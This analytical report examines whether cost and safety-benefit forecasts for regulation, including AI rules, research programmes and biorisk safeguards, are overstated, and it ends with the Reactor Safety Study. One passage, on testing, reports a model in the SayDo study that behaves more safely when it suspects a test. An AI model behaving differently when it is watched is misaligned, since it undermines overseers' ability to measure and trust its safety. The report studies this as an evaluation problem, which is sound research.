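Promoters of public works usually underestimate costs, but regulators often overestimate them. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. Total costs were lower than forecast for 12 rules and higher for six. A common reason for the lower costs was that the rules had cut pollution by less than the agency expected, which suggests that the benefits were overestimated as well.

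Suppose an agency expects a rule to cut emissions by 100,000 tons, at a cost of $100 and a benefit of $300 per ton. It therefore forecasts costs of $10 million and benefits of $30 million. If firms cut only 60,000 tons, costs are $6 million and benefits are $18 million. Both forecasts were too high by two thirds. The benefit-cost ratio is still 3, but the net benefit to society is $12 million instead of $20 million.

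Opponents of a rule can also exaggerate its cost. Before the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, some industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton traded at about $75 in 1997 and $150 when Harrington and colleagues were writing. This is a single example that uses the highest of the early estimates, and the rest of their study was about agencies' figures, not industry's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helped pay for the study, might have welcomed the finding that rules cost less than feared, but it had less reason to welcome the suggestion that benefits were overestimated.

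Harrington and colleagues offer a reason why regulation differs from public works. An agency and its building contractor both want the project to grow, and neither wants attention drawn to rising costs. Companies subject to a rule usually want it to be smaller, and they complain if the agency understates what it will cost them. Informed criticism of benefit forecasts is probably rarer. Companies have a motive to attack these forecasts, but they know far more about their own costs than about how many deaths a rule will prevent, and the people whose lives it saves usually never find out.

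Winston Harrington later examined OMB's comparison in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) and found it problematic. In a larger set of 61 rules, he found that both costs and benefits tended to fall below forecast, with no clear bias in the ratio between them. OMB's finding about ratios also depends on which rules are included. An expanded version of the earlier study by Harrington and colleagues, published in 2000, covered 28 rules and found that the cost per unit of benefit was overestimated about as often as it was underestimated. OMB left out nine of those rules because their forecasts had not come from a US federal agency, and seven of the nine had turned out to be better value than forecast.

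The evidence that agencies overestimate benefits is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make rules look like better value than they are.

### Better comparisons

More recent studies examine more carefully what would have happened without the rule. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, brings together nine of them. Forecasts of benefits or effectiveness under federal rules were too high in ten cases, too low in six and accurate in two. Cost forecasts were too high in six cases and too low in two. He calls this a slight tendency to overestimate both, and warns that the cases are too few for statistical conclusions.

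Five of the six underestimated benefits come from one study of energy standards for household appliances. That study credited the standards with all the technical progress that the government's models had missed, though some of it might have happened anyway. Excluding that study, ten of the remaining 13 benefit forecasts were too high. But five of those ten concern pulp and paper mills, so they are hardly independent.

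One of the nine studies shows how researchers can estimate a missing baseline. The Food and Drug Administration required egg farmers to control *Salmonella enteritidis*, a type of the bacterium that people catch mainly from eggs. Randall Lutter compared it with other types of salmonella that are common in poultry but not in eggs. The calculation is:

**Effect of the rule = change in illness from the egg type − change in illness from the other types**

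If illness from the egg type fell by 20 per cent and illness from the other types fell by 15 per cent, for example, the rule would get credit for 5 percentage points. This comparison works only if illness from all the types would have followed the same trend without the rule. Lutter could not rule out that the rule had no effect, but it may have had a small effect that was hidden by normal variation from year to year.

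Morgenstern also found that agencies sometimes relied on old information about what companies were doing. In at least one case, the EPA overlooked pollution cuts companies had already made under state rules or voluntary schemes. Forecasts for AI rules could easily repeat this mistake, because several leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities.

### California's cybercrime forecast

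In 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Economists at a Berkeley consultancy and at California State University, Sacramento, prepared the economic assessment (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). In its summary, the agency (2024) estimated that the direct benefits to businesses would be $1.5 billion in 2027 and would average almost $19 billion a year over ten years. All of these benefits came from reduced cybercrime, the only benefit the agency quantified.

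The average is more than twelve times the first year's figure, so most of the forecast benefit has to come late in the decade. At a steady growth rate, the benefit would have to rise by about 52 per cent a year, reaching some $66 billion in 2036. If it grew by 25 per cent a year, the average would be only $5 billion. The total therefore depends heavily on how fast cybercrime grows and how much of it the rules prevent years from now, both of which are hard to forecast.

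The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said the agency had grossly overestimated how much cybercrime would cost without the rules, partly because of an arithmetical error (CalChamber, 2024). It also disputed the assumptions about how much audits and risk assessments would save. In terms of the safety-benefit formula, the Chamber was claiming that the agency had inflated both the baseline and the share of harm removed.

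A dispute over arithmetic should be easy to settle, because anyone with the workings can redo the calculation. The assumption about audits is harder to check, because checking it requires knowing how many attacks would have succeeded without them. CalChamber went further and predicted that the rules would leave businesses, consumers and governments worse off. That is also a forecast, and CalChamber's members would have to pay for the audits. CalChamber also complained that the agency had left out continuing costs and lost productivity, which are hard to estimate too.

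The assessment may also have left out real benefits. The California Privacy Protection Agency expected consumers to gain more privacy, more control over their information and less discrimination, but said it could not find reliable information to value these gains. They include much of what people might want from rules on automated decisions. The $19 billion figure is about cybercrime, so it is not an estimate of how much harm from AI the package will prevent.

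The agency approved the rules on 24 July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Kim and Bellamy's *The Essential CA Privacy Update Series Part 3* says the first audit period, for the largest businesses, begins on 1 January 2027. *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, explains that the first certificates are due in 2028 and that many companies have until 2029 or 2030. Companies may improve their security before an audit, but the forecast of $1.5 billion in benefits in 2027 now looks early. Nobody will be able to compare the ten-year forecast with results until well into the 2030s.

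### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and published an impact assessment with it. The act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. The Commission estimated that by 2025 meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs equal 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. Organisations using such systems would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

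The Commission gave no matching figure for harm prevented. It expected fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights, and more trust in AI, but described these benefits in words. This omission is understandable, because it would be difficult to put a price on a fair hiring decision. But the Commission could still have calculated how much harm the rules needed to prevent to justify their cost. For example, the supplier's costs at the top of the range are €14,500. If an unfair decision did €5,000 of damage, the rules would have to prevent about three such decisions over the life of each system to cover those costs. Readers could then have judged whether that was plausible.

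The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. The Commission revised it substantially, and the board approved the new version in March 2021. That approval meant the analysis was good enough to support a proposal, but it did not guarantee the benefits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. A forecast that assumed benefits from 2026 would have been too optimistic on timing alone.

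### British spending on AI safety

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The announcement included a prediction that the technology could raise global economic output by 7 per cent over a decade, but no estimate of how much harm the taskforce would prevent. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

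That is a modest promise. The institute also said that it was not a regulator and that its tests were not meant to certify any system as safe. It has done much of what it promised. It has tested leading models before release, sometimes with its American counterpart, published its testing software, and paid for outside research. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Estimates of how much it will reduce discrimination by AI systems should therefore be lower than before.

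Tests and software are outputs, and they reduce harm only if someone acts on them. To measure the safety benefit, an evaluator would need to know which safeguards developers changed because of the institute's tests, and whether those developers would have found the same weaknesses themselves. No published evaluation appears to estimate this. "Minimising surprise" is also hard to measure, because a year without surprises could mean the institute was well informed or nothing surprising happened.

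The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI systems were about to do. ARIA hoped to provide numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft. Such guarantees would be far easier to check than a general promise to make AI safer. But they would hold only as far as the model of the world was accurate, and ARIA did not estimate how much the work would reduce the overall risk from AI.

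If an ARIA programme failed, that would not show that the agency had exaggerated, because Parliament set it up to fund research with a high risk of failure. The law also lets ARIA give particular weight to the possible benefits of such research. A description of success is misleading only if readers take it for a forecast, and ARIA could prevent that by publishing its estimated chance of success, even a low one. The National Audit Office's audit of ARIA's accounts can show that the agency spent its money properly, but not how much safer its work has made anyone. Outsiders also have less power to get information from ARIA than from most public bodies, because it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

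### Inflated numbers and missing ones

Of these four AI cases, only California's includes a figure for the value of harm prevented, and that figure is for cybercrime. The EU quantified costs but not benefits, and the two British bodies described aims and activities. Unquantified safety benefits are therefore more common here than inflated figures, though four cases are too few to say how common either is among governments.

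Missing numbers can make a programme look better or worse than it is. Supporters can suggest that it will prevent a catastrophe without saying how likely it is to do so. Opponents can compare a precise cost with a benefit that appears as zero in the accounts. Critics can at least try to correct an inflated number, as CalChamber did with the cybercrime forecast.

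## Do safety researchers and advocates overstate what their proposals will achieve?

Applicants for research grants usually have to say what good their work will do, often years before anyone can know. People who propose AI safety research or campaign for new rules face the same demand, and few of their forecasts can yet be compared with results. The most direct evidence of exaggeration comes from other fields of research.

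### What academics admit about grant applications

Research funders in Britain and Australia have required applicants to describe how their work might benefit society. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics about these statements at two research-intensive universities, one in each country. Some admitted exaggerating the expected impact to win funding. Social Science Space's *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories* (2020) lists words that applicants used to describe the statements, including "lies", "hoodwink" and "game-playing".

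These admissions are good evidence of strategic misrepresentation, because the academics were describing what they knew when they applied. But two universities are a small sample, and the interviews can't show how much applicants exaggerated or how many did so. The question itself is part of the problem, because researchers usually can't predict what will follow from a project, and an applicant who has to name an impact may write down a hopeful guess. Chubb's doctoral thesis, *Instrumentalism and Epistemic Responsibility*, found that competition could harm academics' integrity, but also that a sense of responsibility was a key reason they tried to make their research useful.

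Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, counted promotional words such as "groundbreaking" in 901,717 abstracts of successful applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Wilcox, in *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications*, reports their finding that 130 such adjectives were on average 1,378 per cent more frequent in 2020 than in 1985. That average gives a word that hardly anyone used in 1985 the same weight as a common one. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024) reports that the total rose much less, from about 6,000 promotional words per million to 13,000.

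*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,439 applications, including rejected ones, because successful applications alone can't show whether hype helps. Research by members of the same team, described in Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), found that scientists who used more promotional language were more likely to get funding. But their proposals also tended to be more innovative, and the resulting papers appeared in more influential journals, so some of the enthusiasm may have been accurate. Words like "groundbreaking" also don't specify an amount of benefit, so nobody can calculate a benefit shortfall from them.

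Nobody appears to have interviewed AI safety researchers in the same way. They also compete for grants, so some of them probably exaggerate. Even if none do, the selection effect would make the winning proposals look somewhat better than they are.

### The Center for AI Safety's forecasts

The Center for AI Safety came closer to a business case in 2023, when it released models of how much research its programmes, and some run by others, would generate for the money. These programmes are meant to draw more people into AI safety research.

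The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, done now, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the models add up the work over 60 years:

**Research years = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × job weight × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t***

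The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it. Suppose a $100,000 programme reaches 100 scientists, and each moves 1 per cent of their research from something irrelevant to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Ignoring the other adjustments, each scientist contributes 0.6 research years, so the programme adds 60, or 600 per million dollars.

The modellers gave a professor ten times the weight of a research scientist, and an engineer or doctoral student a tenth of a research scientist's weight. They treated research a year from now as 20 per cent less valuable than research today. This table shows the results for several programmes, with a year's salary for one unusually able scientist for comparison.

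| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
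| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

On these figures, one social event is worth nearly two years of an exceptional scientist's work, at about a two-hundredth of the cost. This result assumes that the event slightly changed what some 300 people worked on for years afterwards. The modellers asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on and how that might have changed, then adjusted the answers. Nobody had surveyed the participants before and after the event.

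The social event cost so little that it would still rank above the scientist if its effect were a hundred times smaller, but its benefit would be zero if it changed nobody's research. The prize's lead over the scientist is less secure, because it depends on modelling the scientist's safety work as ending with the grant, while a small effect on people who enter the prize lasts for years. If the scientist continued for ten years without further funding, the scientist's figure would rise from 170 to about 750, nearly twice the figure for the prize.

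The choice of discount rate greatly affects the totals but has much less effect on the ranking of the conference programmes. Discounting, together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving the field, cuts the benefit of all three about fourteenfold. The relevance weights affect the totals even more. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible views about which topics are important could produce totals more than a thousand times apart.

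The formula also omits the probability of harm and how much the research would reduce it, so a programme could produce all the forecast research years without making anyone safer. The modellers avoided estimating the reduction in risk because it would have required much stronger assumptions.

The models show little sign of deliberate exaggeration. The centre's own summer course came out far worse than paying a scientist, although the centre had already discontinued the course. Where the modellers were very unsure about other organisations' programmes, they leaned towards optimism, whereas a promoter trying to make its own work look good would have been pessimistic about them.

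Because the centre published its code, outsiders could question individual assumptions, which they could not have done if it had only said that the social event strengthened the field. One reader worked out that the modellers had assumed the event would make attendees' research about 25 per cent more relevant, which he found surprising. He also noticed that the code seemed to use two different attendance figures, 400 and about 312. Another reader asked where the estimates of changed careers came from. The modellers described their informal method and said they would prefer to use surveys in future.

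### Forecasts of biological risk

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate a reduction in risk directly. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median answers from the experts:

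- The baseline risk was 0.3 per cent.
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the risk would be 1.25 per cent.
- If AI had that ability but certain safeguards were in place, the risk would be 0.4 per cent.

Under the package of safeguards, developers would keep their model weights private and protect their models against users' attempts to get round the rules, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If AI has the dangerous ability, the package removes 0.85 percentage points of risk, about two thirds of the total. If AI doesn't have it, the package can hardly remove more than the original 0.3 points. Anyone who quotes the larger benefit without mentioning this condition is assuming that AI has the dangerous ability.

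The size of the harm matters as much as the change in its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, also a difference of 0.85 percentage points, if AI helped enough science graduates to make viruses and plan attacks. It puts the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If every epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the minimum in the institute's question, the same rise in probability would mean 850 expected deaths a year.

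Estimates of extinction risk differ far more. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01 per cent and the median biorisk expert put it at 1 per cent. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be a hundred times as valuable on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters'. Experts may give higher estimates without being dishonest, either because they know more about the subject or because people who think the risk is high are more likely to make a career of studying it.

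### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this danger in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

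Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and people with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

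Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was a success rate of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without. They also greatly overestimated novices without AI, so they may simply have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

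Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a safeguard removed the same share of the risk, its estimated benefit would therefore be a third smaller than under the old baseline.

The first of these medians, 0.3 per cent in the second survey, is also surprising because experts in the 2025 study had said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before the second survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. But it suggests that even experts' forecasts of a fivefold rise in risk once AI reaches a given capability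 are a weak basis for valuing a safeguard.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Many participants may also have used the models badly, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

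Later models may help novices more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held the novices back, better models could change the result, but a lack of practical skill would be harder for a chatbot to fix. Novices already gain a lot from AI on biology tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed experts on several such tests.

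The trial also provides little direct evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise bad advice and might need less help to do serious harm. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four leading models came out while it was running.

Forecasters have erred in the reassuring direction too. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory but underestimated how soon it would do well on the test, which doesn't look like a consistent effort to exaggerate. Luca Righetti helped to write both the 2025 study, which reported worrying forecasts, and the paper on the trial, which reported evidence against them.

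### What is it worth to prevent extinction?

Some advocates value safety measures by the number of future people who would otherwise never live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, so almost any measure with a chance of working looks worthwhile.

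David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues that such calculations overstate the benefit. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he points out that Bostrom's reduction applies to the risk over the whole future, about a billion years. Humanity would have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk in each century stayed below about two in a million, so a reduction that sounds tiny requires almost perfect safety throughout that time.

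Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) considers a more realistic goal, reducing the risk in the present century only. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. A measure that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is:

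***fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv***

If the risk of extinction stays the same from century to century, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. When the risk is higher, a measure that halves it removes more risk, but humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Advocates who say that the danger is high and will stay high therefore can't use it to claim an astronomical benefit.

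Advocates can justify a much larger benefit from reducing risk if they expect the danger to pass. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, and each century is worth *v*. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000*v*, and halving this century's risk is worth 100*v*, 200 times as much as if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Some advocates expect such a fall, for example because they think a safe and very capable AI could protect people from other threats. Thorstad replies that they need strong evidence that risk will fall so far and stay low. His own figures also depend on assumptions, and the benefit is larger if later centuries are worth more than this one.

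Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of this dispute in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive today, justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion on measures against threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, which they think would reduce existential risk over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

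For 330 million Americans, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save roughly 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, a little less than American agencies commonly use, the benefit is $3.3 trillion before discounting, about eight times the cost. The package would break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.012 percentage points.

That margin is comfortable for a road, but perhaps not for a risk where informed people's estimates can differ a hundredfold. Shulman and Thornley rely partly on estimates from researchers who are worried about these threats, and nobody has measured how much such a package would achieve. Their argument is still the better guide for governments, because its conclusion doesn't depend on how many people will live in a million years.

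### Do advocates have less reason to exaggerate?

Advocates can fairly reply that they deserve less suspicion than developers because few of them will become rich if a grant or a bill succeeds. But the academics whom Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed weren't going to get rich either. A grant can pay for a researcher's job and team, and some people exaggerated to secure these. Conviction can have a similar effect without any money, since someone who believes a catastrophe is close may be quick to accept a high estimate of what a remedy would do.

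Advocates can also argue that their figures leave out benefits that are hard to quantify. The Center for AI Safety's models give no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so a campaign that led to an excellent law would score zero. A research grant may train people who do their best work ten years later on something else. Omissions like these could make some forecasts too low. California's privacy agency made a similar omission when it left out the gains in privacy and fairness that its rules were supposed to bring.

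Forecasts can also leave out harms. A new safety technique may make a model more useful and so speed up its release, and a badly written law may take up time that engineers would have spent finding real flaws. Advocates who claim unmeasured benefits should look just as carefully for unmeasured harms.

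## Why is a safety benefit harder to check than a passenger forecast?

A year after a railway opens, the operator can count its passengers and compare the total with the forecast. Some of those passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, so the count doesn't fully measure the railway's benefit, but it does test the forecast in the business case. Someone who promotes an AI safety measure predicts that it will prevent disasters, which nobody can count because they don't happen.

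### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

If a system has run many times without a failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound on its failure rate by dividing three by the number of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calls such bounds classical. After 300 clean runs, we can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs.

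A clean record never shows that the rate is zero. When language models made no mistakes in a million attempts at school maths problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gave their failure rate as somewhere between zero and 5.3 in a million. (The rule of three would give 3 in a million. The higher figure corresponds to 99.5 per cent confidence.)

For a yearly risk of catastrophe, each year counts as one run. Ten years without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk as high as 26 per cent a year. This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is inaccurate for so few runs.

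### Detecting a halved risk

To measure a safety benefit, an evaluator has to detect a change in the risk. Suppose each AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a promoter says that a new safeguard will cut this to 0.5 per cent. The evaluator watches systems that have the safeguard and counts disasters. She wants at most a 5 per cent chance of crediting a useless safeguard, and an 80 per cent chance of recognising one that works as promised. By the normal approximation, the number of system-years she needs (one system running for one year) is:

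***n* = [1.645√(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842√(0.005 × 0.995)]² ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 1,990**

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for a 5 per cent chance of crediting a useless safeguard and an 80 per cent chance of crediting one that works. In 2,000 system-years, the expected number of disasters is 20 if the safeguard is useless and 10 if it works. If an appraiser credits the safeguard when there are 12 or fewer disasters, she will credit a useless one about 4 per cent of the time and a working one about 79 per cent of the time.

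Even if the safeguard works, about ten disasters will probably happen before anyone can confirm it. With 20 systems in use, that would take a century. If the disaster would affect the whole world, it would take 2,000 years, because there is only one world to observe. Telling a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent would take ten times as long.

This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the old risk was exactly 1 per cent, that the risk is the same for every system and constant over time, that disasters are independent and that nobody overlooks one. If she has to estimate the old risk from a comparison group, she needs about 3,700 system-years in each group.

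### Why more data may not help

Even a long record shows only what happened with the measure in place. Harm may also fall without it, as American workplace injuries did after Congress overturned a rule meant to prevent them. Researchers can sometimes find a comparison group for a common harm, as Lutter did for salmonella, but if the harm has never happened, neither group will have any cases to compare.

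AI systems also change faster than evidence about them builds up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that OpenAI deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions complicate that comparison. A good record for one model is therefore weak evidence about a model released a few months later.

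Some nuclear experts similarly object to accident statistics because engineers change reactors after every serious accident. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers learn from mistakes. This reply is stronger for nuclear power, which has more than 400 reactors, many of which run for decades, than for AI models that last a few months.

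Developers usually adopt several safeguards at once, which makes it hard to say what each one achieves. Suppose a filter would stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests on its own, and so would checks on users' accounts. If the two fail independently, together they stop 99 per cent. Whichever is adopted second adds only 9 percentage points, yet the sponsors of each can truthfully say that it stops 90 per cent on its own. If both miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. A developer could measure what a safeguard adds by switching it off, but that would be reckless if the safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

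Tests avoid some of these problems, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots and sometimes faced hazardous tasks. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, but carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. If suspicion did cause the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by about 40 per cent.

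Developers can check for this by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for the model, except in tests where people tried to get round its safeguards. OpenAI's researchers found that their models were much more likely to treat a conventional safety test as a test than to treat a real conversation as one. Both comparisons would miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

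### The Reactor Safety Study

American nuclear officials had to judge the risk of reactor accidents before any large commercial reactor had melted down. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who estimated the probability of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

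The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. Tom Wellock, an NRC historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011) that some AEC officials wanted a calculation that would prove reactors safe. They commissioned one from Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

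Rasmussen's team drew event trees, which start with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch on whether each safety system works or fails. They used fault trees to estimate each system's chance of failing from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves and the likelihood of human error. They then combined the probabilities of all the paths that ended with a melted core.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. It said its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. Its summary said that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single event.

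At the time, reactors of this kind had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could only show that the risk was below about 1.5 per cent a year, which is 300 times the study's estimate of one in 20,000. Supporting that estimate from experience alone would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, so nearly all the confidence in it had to come from the model.

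After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "a conscientious and honest effort" and thought the method was sound. But they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, and they were certain the real uncertainty was larger than a factor of five. The data were sparse, and the study's team had examined only two reactors in detail and dealt badly with failures that share a cause.

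Control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, were the panel's main example of a shared cause. The chance that a single rod would fail was about one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that three neighbouring ones all fail is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1 per cent of the cases where one does, the chance is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times as high, and the panel could see no good reason to prefer the geometric mean. The same question arises for AI safeguards if one trick can get past all of them.

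The panel found errors in the other direction too. For example, the team gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the agency's response. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It told staff to mention how hard it is to be confident in risk estimates that are far too low to confirm from experience. But it supported wider use of the method, especially for comparing dangers. A staff survey, circulated by an NRC lawyer also named Lewis (1979), had found that few licensing decisions depended on the study but that most of the agency's letters about it left out the uncertainties.

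Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Small coolant leaks and operator mistakes contributed, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as important dangers. The study was therefore more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how safe reactors were overall.

*WASH-1400* (1981) reports that the nuclear industry's own reviewers thought the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study but concluded that it had most likely overestimated the risk by a factor of 12 and been far too certain, with error bars too small by a factor of 13.

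### How often reactors have melted since

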